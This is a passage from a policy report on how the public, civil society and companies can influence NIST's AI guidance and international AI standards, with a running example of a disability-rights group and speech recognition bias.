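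- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group studies weaknesses in large language models.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring AI in those fields.

BENGAL is the only group with "bias" in its name, but it's an unlikely place to work on a hiring tool that ranks older applicants too low. Its partner is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and its goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST lists four problems for the group to study: misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Some findings could help elsewhere, since a model that makes reasoning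 errors about a foreign government may also make them about a benefits claim. But NIST does not mention the people a model is used on in its description of the group.

The list of problems also includes misinformation, so NIST has a group working on it while under instructions to remove references to it from the AI RMF. The two are compatible if the administration objects to advising companies on what people may say but not to measuring whether a model's statements are true.

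Three other groups look more useful to someone concerned about harmful bias. In the documentation group, a member could propose that a dataset's description show which populations the data cover and which they leave out. Such a description might have shown the bank with the speech recogniser how few of the training recordings came from people who stammer. In the evaluation methods group, a member could argue that the lack of tests for small populations is one of the "gaps" NIST wants to identify. The annotation group is preparing tools to assess the effects of AI, which could include effects on particular groups of people. NIST doesn't promise any of this, but it all seems to fit the groups' descriptions.

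### Routes that need no membership

The roughly 400 responses to NIST's request for information on AI agent security are public. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments among them and links to filings from about 70 organisations. Most of these organisations are companies or trade associations, and none has a name that identifies it as a civil rights or disability group. A technology policy think tank selected these filings, so the other submissions could include such a group.

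In these filings, respondents most often said that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, including the AI RMF, to cover agents. Many also wanted more human oversight as the stakes rise. Wallsten and Oh Lam considered whether large firms might capture the process and judged that this was not currently a major concern, because the filings came from many kinds of technology business with competing products. That is a good argument about competition between firms, but it is much less reassuring to people outside the industry, since competing companies may still all prefer not to consult the people their products affect.

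The comment round most relevant to bias was on the TEVV-Athlon, a draft method for the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards work, describes the method in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An organisation uses the four-stage method to design its own assessment around whatever it wants to measure, then puts its AI system through "events" that produce data on those questions. As with MEASURE 2.11, a bank would test how its system handles callers who stammer only if it had already thought of them.

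Anyone could comment on the TEVV-Athlon until 6 October 2026. NIST particularly wanted to hear from organisations that conduct evaluations and from people who use the results, such as business decision-makers, procurement specialists and researchers. People whom the evaluated systems might harm could also comment, but NIST did not single them out, as was also the case with the AI RMF concept paper of 2021.

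NIST's other recent calls for comment were mostly about security. Comments on the *AI Data Center Security Analysis* closed on 25 September. Those on the national database of software vulnerabilities closed on 13 October, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). With the TEVV-Athlon, that made three deadlines in less than three weeks. The subjects differ enough that few small organisations would have wanted to answer all three, but an organisation would still have had to read the notices to decide which were relevant to it.

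NIST is still taking comments on two drafts. One covers attacks against machine-learning systems and is open until 18 December. The other covers how to measure the increase in what people can do with AI, known as uplift, and is open until 22 February 2027. Bias would be a side issue in both, but someone could raise it, for example by asking whether the participants in an uplift study represent the wider population.

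A community of interest allows more contact with NIST than a comment round. In April 2026 NIST invited all stakeholders to join one for its planned AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. Members can attend seminars and working sessions, and respond to any requests for information, position papers and drafts that follow, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). As of its 30 September 2026 update, NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed only a concept note for the profile. People who join at this stage could therefore influence the profile's scope, which people commenting on a finished draft usually can't.

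NIST also recommends that anyone following its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, join a community of interest. It issued a preliminary draft of the profile for comment and scheduled a workshop for 14 January 2026 so participants could discuss the draft with staff.

The clearest public record of what participants told NIST comes from a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, reports their views. The term "incidents" covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks, which is broad enough to include some cases of discrimination. NIST named areas for future work, including an update to its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers,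 deployers and users. This comes closer than most of NIST's AI consultations to the IAP2 promise of telling people how their input influenced a decision, although the decisions are still to come.

In spring 2026 NIST and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also organised online roundtables on barriers to adopting AI in healthcare, financial services and education. Registration closed on 31 March. The organisers asked for examples of successful and unsuccessful adoption, so a patient group could have described a diagnostic tool that failed its members. NIST planned to use the results to choose evaluation projects that would lower the barriers. Discrimination would therefore count as a problem partly because it discourages people from using AI. That is a narrower concern than the harm itself, but it could still lead NIST to test for bias.

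Another possible route for individuals is to serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee or its subcommittee on law enforcement, which advise the president rather than NIST directly. NIST has invited applications and nominations for both, but only a few people can serve. The call mentions the AI Action Plan, so it dates from July 2025 or later, and it is better evidence than the statute that the administration intends to use the committee.

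### How far each route goes

The last column places each route on the IAP2 scale by how it is supposed to work. None reaches "empower", because NIST or the White House always makes the final decision.

| Route | Who can enter | What NIST asks for | What the public can see | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information, such as agent security | Anyone | Written answers to set questions | The submissions | Consult |
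| Comments on a draft, such as the TEVV-Athlon | Anyone | Corrections, gaps and suggestions | The draft and any later version | Consult |
| Community of interest on critical infrastructure | Any stakeholder | Repeated input, before and after drafting | The concept note and any later drafts | Involve |
| Workshop on AI incidents | People from government, industry, academia and other communities | Experience of current practice and its gaps | A report of participants' views | Consult |
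| Sector roundtables | People who registered by 31 March 2026 | Examples of AI adoption that worked or failed | NIST planned to publish the barriers | Consult |
| Webinars | Anyone who registers | Questions and feedback | The presentation | Inform, with some consultation |
| AI consortium | Organisations that pass screening and sign an agreement | Joint research | General aims, but not the complete list of activities | Involve or collaborate |

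The routes in this table that allow more influence tend to require more of participants. Anyone can send a comment in an evening, with no further involvement. Joining a community of interest means attending sessions for months, and joining the consortium means signing a contract. Some of this commitment is unavoidable, because joint research requires continued involvement. The secrecy is easier to avoid, as NIST showed when it published participants' views from its incident workshop without much delay.

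"Collaborate" also overstates the role of consortium members. They share the research, but the published terms don't give them a say in what NIST puts in its guidance. NIST can change the consortium's activities when government priorities change, and says it cannot guarantee that it will use what members submit.

### A disability-rights group and an AI company

Suppose a disability-rights group with three paid staff wants companies to report separately how well their speech recognition works for people who stammer. A large AI company that sells speech recognition would prefer NIST to let developers choose the tests. Both have a reasonable case and can use every route in the table that is still open.

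The TEVV-Athlon draft was the best opportunity for both the group and the company. The group could have asked NIST to tell evaluators to identify people who might get worse results and recruit enough of them to measure the difference. The company could have tried the method on its own product and reported where it was slow or ambiguous. NIST staff would probably have found the company's comment easier to use, because it would have contained the practical evaluation experience they had asked for. But the company might never have thought of stammering, and then NIST would not have learned from its comment that anything was missing.

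The company's point could also reach NIST more than once, because its trade association and a second association it belongs to can each submit a separate comment. The group might get other charities to support its letter, but someone on its small staff would have to organise that.

The group could usefully comment even in the security rounds. Several companies told NIST that a person should approve an AI agent's more consequential actions. Suppose an agent is about to renew an expensive contract and displays a button that disappears after ten seconds. A blind user whose screen reader can't find the button, or a user who needs more time to press it, can't use that safeguard. Security engineers could easily miss this problem, which the group would notice at once. To comment, though, the group would first have to recognise that a notice about "AI agent systems" was relevant to its members.

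In the critical infrastructure community, the group could ask how an AI system that manages a power grid should treat households that depend on electric ventilators. The company could explain what its models can and can't predict. Both could attend the same sessions, though each session would occupy a third of the group's staff for an afternoon.

The group would find it harder to join the consortium. It could apply if it is a legal entity and can offer something on NIST's list. In 2023 it could have offered expertise in fairness. Now it would do better to offer "data and data documentation", perhaps recordings that people who stammer have agreed to share. These would be technically useful, and a large company may not have them. But if the group has only its members' experience to offer, it would have to argue that this counts as expertise in testing or governance, and NIST might not agree.

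If NIST accepted the application, the group would need someone to check the contract and would have to name every volunteer who helped with the research. A volunteer who stammers and was happy to test a prototype for an afternoon might not want a federal agreement to link them to a disability group. The group would also have to keep quiet about the work. Campaigning groups gain support by telling people what they are doing and what they have won, so this rule would hurt the group more than the company.

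The company has lawyers to read the contract and engineers to name in it. It could put different employees on several task groups and offer models as well as expertise. It would lose some publicity, but it could still benefit from hearing how NIST is thinking about tests.

The company may also have routes that the group can't use. NIST's March slides show that CAISI, the centre for testing advanced AI, has agreements with leading AI labs that give it privileged access to models before and after release. Under these agreements, CAISI and the labs confidentially share test results to improve safeguards and evaluation methods. In July 2026 NIST also unveiled a platform for grading AI models in selected areas with exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The case for CAISI's access is strong, since it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides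 it. But the access also gives the company regular contact with NIST staff who decide how to test AI.

CAISI might also want the group's help. Besides AI companies, it has agreements with universities and research organisations that supply private tests or data, and a carefully built set of recordings from people who stammer could be valuable to NIST in the same way. But CAISI works mainly on national security, cyberattacks and the general capabilities of models, so the group would have to persuade it that a telephone line for bank customers falls within that work.

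The group's request fits the AI RMF better than it fits any of these projects. The group could ask NIST to widen MEASURE 2.11, so that a company that failed to identify a group at the mapping stage would still have to look for unequal results later. NIST has announced no comment period for the revision, so the group would have to write without a published question to answer or a deadline by which NIST will consider the letter. The company faces the same formal limits, but it can raise the framework with NIST staff it already meets. Those staff may work in the wrong part of NIST, because the Information Technology Laboratory leads work on the framework, not CAISI.

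## Who gets to shape the formal standards that follow?

NIST is writing two pieces of AI guidance to give to a standards body, whose members can change them, reject them or turn them into an international standard. Anyone can comment while NIST is writing them, but after that, people mostly have to join a committee to have a say.

### How a text becomes an international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, is made up of national standards bodies, one per country. Experts from companies, universities and governments do most of the writing, but each participating country has one vote.

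| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Someone entitled to propose a project does so, often with a first text | National bodies vote, and several must promise experts |
| Working draft | Experts write and argue in a working group | The experts, by consensus |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments, and the experts revise | The committee, by consensus |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment on a nearly complete text | National bodies, by ballot |
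| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no; the committee can skip this stage if the enquiry draft needs no technical changes | National bodies, by ballot |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard, and usually sell it | |

An enquiry draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and nine vote no, the draft fails despite 70% support.

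For ISO, consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, which does not require unanimity. This rule protects a minority that takes part, because the others have to deal with its objection before they move on, but it doesn't protect people who are absent, since they can't keep up opposition to a text they haven't seen.

The United States forms its position in INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, the US advisory group to SC 42. INCITS is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. An American company that wants to change an SC 42 draft therefore first has to persuade other Americans, many of them from competing companies.

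Companies are prominent on that committee. INCITS's *AI*, the committee's web page, lists a chair from CertientAI, a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. None of the four comes from a university, a government agency or a civil society group, though officers do not write the standard alone and the members still vote. ITI, the trade association that commented in all four rounds on the AI RMF, sponsors INCITS, and ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) lists an ITI email address for the INCITS contact.

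### What a seat costs

Any US-based organisation with a direct interest can join INCITS, but it has to pay a membership fee and cover its expert's time and travel. NIST also pays to take part. In a procurement notice, it proposed to buy membership of the INCITS executive board for 2026, along with a "voluntary assessment" for a JTC 1 meeting that the United States was hosting. NIST justified the purchase partly by saying that INCITS balances the interests of all stakeholders.

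Time is usually the larger burden. An ISO project often takes about three years. Suppose the disability-rights group with three paid staff assigns one of them to a single project for four hours a week, including meetings, reading and writing. Over three years of 46 working weeks, that is 552 hours, or nearly 14 full-time weeks. If the same person also attends two week-long international meetings a year, the total rises to about 20 weeks, roughly 5% of all the work the group can do in that period. At $3,000 a trip, travel would add $18,000, before any membership fee. Attending online would avoid the travel expense but take the same number of hours.

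A large technology company can spread this across a standards department, and may recover the cost if the final text suits its products. A university can sometimes count the work as research. A small AI company has the same trouble as the charity, though it has a commercial reason to try. People who have lost a job or a loan because of an AI system have no employer to send them.

### The Zero Drafts pilot

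NIST began its AI Standards Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025 to let more people contribute to preliminary standards before the committee work starts. NIST set out the process on the project's web page:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones to pursue, how broad each should be and what existing work to build on.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. After public input on the outline, NIST publishes a full draft.
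4. NIST revises the draft after further rounds of input.
5. NIST submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

NIST offered four topics and chose two: how developers should document AI models and datasets for the public, and how organisations should test and evaluate AI. It set aside a map of AI concepts and terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, though it may return to them. The testing text is still an outline. In a bulletin, NIST (2025) described it as an overarching framework to help people design tests for particular systems and asked for comments by 12 September 2025.

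*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by the project lead, Dunietz, lists four sources of input: email, listening sessions, a working group on AI standards coordination and the NIST AI consortium. Outside organisations host the listening sessions, so a charity could gather 20 people who stammer, in its office or on a call, and invite NIST staff to listen. Such a session is much cheaper than a seat on INCITS and reaches people who would never write to a federal agency.

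NIST has two aims for the pilot, speed and wider participation, and says pursuing both at once is "especially challenging." AI standards have to come quickly, or companies and governments will adopt conflicting rules. The standards also need input from people who don't normally work on them, including those affected by AI systems.

The most obvious conflict is over time. NIST took 16 months from the launch to produce its first full draft. Each further round of input would probably add several months, and the committee stages are still to come. On its web page, NIST promises "further rounds of input" on drafts but calls the next revision of the documentation text "possibly final". If it is final, the public will have had one chance to comment on the full wording.

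Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a conference in May 2026 that involving a wide range of professionals has long been difficult. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), she said that conversations often focused too much on technical processes, so other people couldn't see how their own work fitted in. Experts in a hurry may not want to take the time to explain those processes. On the same panel, Dunietz said the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems, which companies still use widely.

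NIST also considers speed when choosing topics. It looks for those with a "science-backed body of work", because experts can agree more quickly on established practice. It therefore limited the documentation draft to datasets and models, and left out whole AI systems, on which practice is less mature. This is sensible if the aim is to finish, but the systems people use can have problems that such documentation misses. Suppose the bank's telephone line hangs up on a caller who stammers because software around the speech recogniser ends the call after two seconds of silence. The model's documentation could be complete and accurate without mentioning the two-second limit.

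The two aims do not always conflict. An early comment can reveal a dispute that would otherwise hold up a ballot two years later. A good starting text also saves committee members some drafting, and Dunietz's slides show NIST submitting its text "at an advanced stage". Nobody can yet say whether the pilot saves time overall, because no zero draft has gone through the committee stages.

### From the outline to the July 2026 draft

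NIST published its *Extended Outline* (2025) on documentation in September 2025 and asked for input by 17 October. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) followed with the full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July 2026. ANSI publicised it on 31 July in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), nearly seven weeks before the comment deadline of 16 September.

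Both versions contain templates, which are lists of fields for a developer to fill in and publish.

| Subject | Outline, September 2025 | Draft, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fields | Six for datasets, eight for models | Seven for datasets, eight for models |
| How firmly NIST asks for them | All recommended | One required in each template, most of the rest optional |
| Versions for particular uses | A possibility | Anyone can write one, and NIST supplies two default versions |
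| Consultation with affected people | No field | An optional field |
| Testing by outsiders | No separate field | An optional field |
| NIST's role after the hand-over | No more influence than "a typical contributor" | "Just one voice among many", though NIST expects to contribute heavily |

NIST's draft is stricter than its outline about the template's structure but requires less content. The outline recommended that developers fill in every main field. Under the draft, developers must follow the structure to claim conformity with the standard, but the only main field they have to complete is the one that identifies the dataset or model. A company could therefore conform to the basic template by publishing only a model's name and version, which are enough to identify it.

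That weakness is partly deliberate. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the basic templates flexible to suit every kind of organisation, and put most of the detail into "profiles", which are versions of a template for a particular use, country or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field required but can't weaken the basic template. A developer must also state whether it claims to conform to the basic template or to a particular profile, so a careful buyer would know which claim it had made.

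Several organisations published their comments on the outline. The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the project but asked for guidance on whole systems, according to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, an article from the civil society project CADE. The Center also wanted developers to disclose whether their training and test data overlapped, since a model can score well on examples it has already seen. CADE reports that the Center also objected to NIST's minimal section on governance, meaning how an organisation makes and checks its decisions.

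BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, wanted tiered documentation and more protection for sensitive proprietary information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also responded with a letter offering NIST continued support (Richards, 2025).

The July draft gave both sides something they wanted. NIST added a governance field for datasets and recommended that developers fill it in, along with the one for models. The draft still excludes whole systems and has no field for overlapping data, although a reader might notice the same dataset listed under both training and evaluation. For BSA, the three levels of obligation and the profiles come close to tiers. A developer that can't disclose a dataset can describe its characteristics instead, to the extent that this suits the developer's objectives.

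None of this proves who persuaded NIST. In the outline, NIST had already suggested profiles and asked which fields should be compulsory, so it might have made the same changes without BSA's letter. Amironesei and Dunietz refer to "extensive stakeholder input" and to strong support for standardisation from many stakeholders, "most notably from industry". They do not name or count the contributors, or list the suggestions that NIST rejected.

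They rightly advise that a developer that has consulted its audience about its documentation can increase trust and accountability by explaining what people said, how it acted or didn't act on that, and why. This is very close to the promise at the "consult" level of the IAP2 scale. NIST could follow the same advice when it publishes the final version.

### What developers would disclose about bias

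No field in the July draft has "bias" in its name, but several could reveal bias, depending on how a developer fills them in. The table shows how firmly NIST asks for these fields in its default profiles, which are more demanding than the basic templates.

| What the developer would disclose | Status in the default profiles |
| --- | --- |
| The people or groups a model could benefit or affect | Optional |
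| Test results broken down, which could mean by group | Optional |
| Consultation with affected parties, its findings and any action taken | Optional |
| Testing by outsiders | Optional |
| Limits found in testing that users might not expect | Recommended if there are any |
| A model's risks and impacts | Recommended if someone has publicly documented harm from this model or a similar one |
| A dataset's risks and impacts | Required if someone has publicly documented harm from this dataset or a similar one |
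| Whether a dataset suits its purpose, including how its data are distributed | Required if the dataset has a defined purpose |

NIST has stricter requirements for datasets than for models. The developer of a speech recognition dataset would have to say how it checked that the recordings suited the task, and could mention there that very few of the speakers stammer. But a developer could conform to the default model profile without publishing any test results, because NIST only recommends the evaluation field.

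Publishing separate failure rates for fluent callers and callers who stammer would be optional for the bank's speech recogniser. NIST would recommend disclosing the gap as an unexpected limit if the developer had found it in its own tests, but a developer that had never tested for it would have nothing to disclose.

NIST recommends risk analysis for a model once somebody has publicly documented harm and traced it to that model or a similar one. A study of one company's speech recogniser could therefore be grounds for analysing its competitors' models too. But somebody outside the company may have to discover and publicise the harm first, which rejected job applicants are rarely in a position to do.

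One reason not to require more is that results broken down by group could reveal private information if the groups are small. The earlier objections to fixed lists in the AI RMF also apply. But both reasons support adding conditions and exceptions more than they support leaving every such result optional. For example, NIST could recommend separate results for each group whenever a developer has enough data to report them reliably.

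Profiles give outsiders another way to influence company practice, because any interested party can write one. The disability-rights group could publish a profile for speech recognition that requires separate results for people who stammer. No developer would have to adopt it, but a bank, a hospital or a state agency could make it a condition of purchase. That might change company practice sooner than an international ballot would.

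### After the public comments

As of early December 2026, nearly three months after comments closed, NIST has not announced a revised documentation draft or a handover to a standards body. It also has not posted the comments on the July draft, although it told contributors that submissions would become part of the public record. A long technical draft takes time to revise, so this isn't evidence of failure. In March, NIST said the next steps were to release and revise full drafts and prepare to submit them, but it gave no dates.

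When the text is ready, NIST will send it to the US committee, INCITS/Artificial Intelligence. If the committee adopts it as a proposal and SC 42 accepts the project, the usual drafting and ballots begin. NIST does not expect to maintain its own version after that, and it warns contributors that the text will probably change.

This is the pilot's main weakness as a form of public participation. Suppose the disability-rights group persuades NIST to recommend separate results for people with speech disabilities. A company that had opposed the change could argue against it again in INCITS, and its experts could do so a third time in an SC 42 working group. Delegates from another country might also remove it for unrelated reasons. The group might not learn that the recommendation had been dropped until the standard appeared.

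Outsiders can still comment. Amironesei and Dunietz say NIST may use late comments when it contributes to the later standards work, so the group could write to NIST again and hope its staff will argue for the group's position. ANSI also lists draft international standards for comment, though the committee has settled most of the text by then. Neither route lets the group reply when someone objects in a meeting.

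The hand-over would be hard to design very differently. If NIST could forbid changes, the other countries in SC 42 would be approving an American text, and few would see much reason to take part. Committee experts may also find mistakes in the draft. Changes need not weaken the provisions on bias. SC 42's members include countries with stricter AI laws than the United States, and the subcommittee has already produced a technical specification on treating unwanted bias. A field that is optional in NIST's draft could become a recommendation in the final standard.

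NIST could still reduce the risk that contributors' input is lost in the hand-over. It could publish a short list of the main public requests, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, and send that to INCITS with the draft. Committee members would then know which lines came from people with direct experience of a problem, and would have to consider that before deleting them. NIST could also report back when the committee changes one of those lines, as far as the committee's confidentiality rules allow.

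The pilot also serves a foreign policy aim, since NIST links it to the AI Action Plan's call to promote innovation-friendly approaches in international standards bodies. NIST therefore has a reason to argue for its text after handing it over, but not necessarily for the parts that affected people contributed.

### The European committee

In Europe, some groups that represent workers, consumers and small businesses have a recognised place in the work of standards committees. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing detailed standards for those duties in a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. More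 is therefore at stake in JTC 21 than in a voluntary US template.

EU law recognises European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standard-setting, and the EU pays part of their costs. These organisations can attend meetings and propose changes, but the national standards bodies vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers and publishes a newsletter to help others follow JTC 21.

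The public gets another chance to comment late in the process, during the "public enquiry". The December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country with a stake in the draft can comment then, even without belonging to a national standards body. The committee has a nearly complete text by that stage but still has to deal with the comments. Under the US pilot, most public comment comes before the formal process starts, when the text is easier to change but the people who will make the final decision may not be listening.

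Recognised places have not produced a balanced committee. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies, a figure Kroet (2025) also notes in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. The report counted 23 members (16%) from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

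Corporate Europe Observatory said it had to compile its own sample because JTC 21 publishes no list of participants. The count also doesn't show who spoke, who wrote the text or whose objections succeeded. One well-prepared union expert could have more influence than several company delegates who rarely attend. Companies also have a fair claim to many of the seats, because they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards.

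The European mix is similar to NIST's. Companies and trade associations supplied half of the entries on the second draft of the AI RMF, and civil rights and digital rights groups supplied 5%, or 11% with think tanks and other non-profits included. The comparison is rough because submitting a comment is very different from holding a committee seat. It still suggests that recognition and some funding aren't enough to bring in many more of these groups, though the number in Europe might have been even lower without them.

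Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the European Commission whether a process with no published minutes, no list of participants and strict confidentiality allowed enough democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which the organisers mention at the start of every meeting and all participants must respect. That is a reasonable answer about the rules for participants, but a code of conduct does not let the public see who took part.

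The campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman put the complaint to the European Commission's president in a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the Commission sent a formal reply. The inquiry concerns how the Commission oversees the standards it adopts, because CEN and CENELEC are not EU institutions.

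The balance has critics within the AI industry as well as among campaigners. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, also found unequal participation and influence in the committees. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Their main concern is the effect on AI providers, especially start-ups, which face significant annual compliance costs and need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice.

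The European process has also been slow. The Commission originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. That December, ETUC reported yet another delivery schedule, which set strict time limits for resolving comments. Participation probably explains only a small part of the delay, because JTC 21 also has to turn new and general legal duties into technical detail. But the time limits show the same conflict that NIST faces. A committee that invites thousands of comments and has only a few weeks to resolve them will probably deal with the easy ones first.

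Some critics would take the most disputed subjects away from these committees. Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests, at the expense of people's fundamental rights, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission to oversee politically contested standards for digital products, as "common specifications". A public authority would then be responsible for the result, which is an advantage when a standard determines how much discrimination a system may produce. However, the Commission would still need technical advice, and companies would still have the most people available to give it.

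The two systems may eventually consider the same text. Under its remit, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, JTC 21 is to consider adopting international standards, including those from SC 42. In June 2025, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had published 11 documents, most of which came from ISO and IEC, including the specification on unwanted bias. If SC 42 turns NIST's documentation draft into a standard and Europe considers adopting it, European trade unions will have a recognised place in that discussion, but the American groups that commented on the original draft will not unless they have joined a committee.

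## Who answers government calls for comment on AI, and do the answers matter?

Few people will ever join a standards committee, so anyone who wants to give the US government formal input on AI will probably do it in a written comment. Researchers who have studied these comments across agencies know a fair amount about who writes them and what evidence they offer, but much less about whether they change what an agency publishes.

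### Who writes in

Aaronson and Moreno counted the public responses to one call for comment on AI in each of three countries. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is part of the Department of Commerce, issued the American call in February 2024. It asked about the risks and benefits of AI models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and use them to run it.

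| Who commented | United States | Australia | Colombia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%), including trade associations and unions |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | See above |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
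| Government bodies | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

The Colombian column isn't quite comparable. The ministry used a form for individuals and asked where they worked, so "universities" in that column mostly means people with university jobs.

Individuals made up 74% of NTIA's commenters but only about a quarter of those on NIST's second draft of the AI RMF. The difference in subject probably explains much of the gap. Programmers who download open models have a stake in whether those models stay available, but few people have a personal stake in the wording of a risk management framework. Aaronson and Moreno describe NTIA's respondents, most of them individuals, as insiders, and report that the 81 anonymous respondents strongly favoured open-source AI.

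The three governments put different amounts of effort into getting people to comment. NTIA officials announced their call in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, and it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people nine days to respond, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Australia allowed two months and held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Its consultation overlapped with an official report on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand that people repay welfare money, and this overlap may have made people more willing to take part.

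Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded, but the response rate is a poor test. One percent of Americans is more than three million people, and a self-selected group of that size still might not represent everyone else. A survey of a thousand randomly chosen people would give a better picture of public opinion. Comments are more useful for finding problems that agency staff have missed, and a single good comment can do that.

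More comments from individuals also wouldn't necessarily give NIST more information about bias. Imbue, an AI company, analysed individuals' comments on a different NTIA call, about AI accountability. The comments were overwhelmingly negative, but they raised concerns about jobs and copyright much more often than discrimination. One reason may be that people harmed by a biased system seldom know that software was involved, as Color Of Change argued, whereas an illustrator notices when clients stop calling.

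### The short comments left out

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of comments to federal agencies on AI. The researchers found 208 AI-related notices in the Federal Register. They kept 40 dockets (a docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information) from ten agencies, choosing those that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as a guidance document or report. These dockets had 13,698 comments, including 146 that the researchers had to request under freedom of information law.

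The researchers analysed only 2,664 of the comments. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group. But the researchers had dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the dropped comments. Most of the other 2,125 were form letters, with an average length of 184 words.

Individuals wrote at least 61% of the comments Tran and colleagues collected, but at most 27% of those they analysed. Businesses are therefore the largest group among those who send long comments, but the study doesn't show that they are the largest among all who respond.

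Dropping short comments makes sense for a study of citations, since most short comments probably cite nothing. But people affected by AI may well write short comments. For example, a customer who stammers could explain in 100 words that a bank's phone line hangs up during long pauses, and the bank's engineers might learn from it.

Tran and colleagues also removed duplicates. Their example is two nearly identical comments, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers said that AI companies had trained systems on their work without consent or payment. The second comment adds no new argument, but it shows the agency that another person has the same problem. Agencies seem to give such comments little weight, since earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

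*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes a similar divide in federal rulemaking generally. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups send enormous submissions that seem intended to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

Tran and colleagues do not list the 40 dockets or report NIST's separately, even in their appendix. Some of NIST's requests for information are probably included, since they fit the selection rules, but the results don't show whether NIST's commenters differ from other agencies'. Tran and colleagues also don't explain why one statistical model in the appendix covers 26 dockets instead of 40.

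### What the longer comments cite

Tran and colleagues used AI models to extract 26,540 citations from the comments and sort them into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites. They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Estimated citations in a typical comment |
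| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | Same | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes both technical reports and company blogs.

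These figures are evidence against "information capture", an account of business influence in which companies submit so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone work this way. They also note that companies often call for evidence-based policy while citing less evidence than most other groups.

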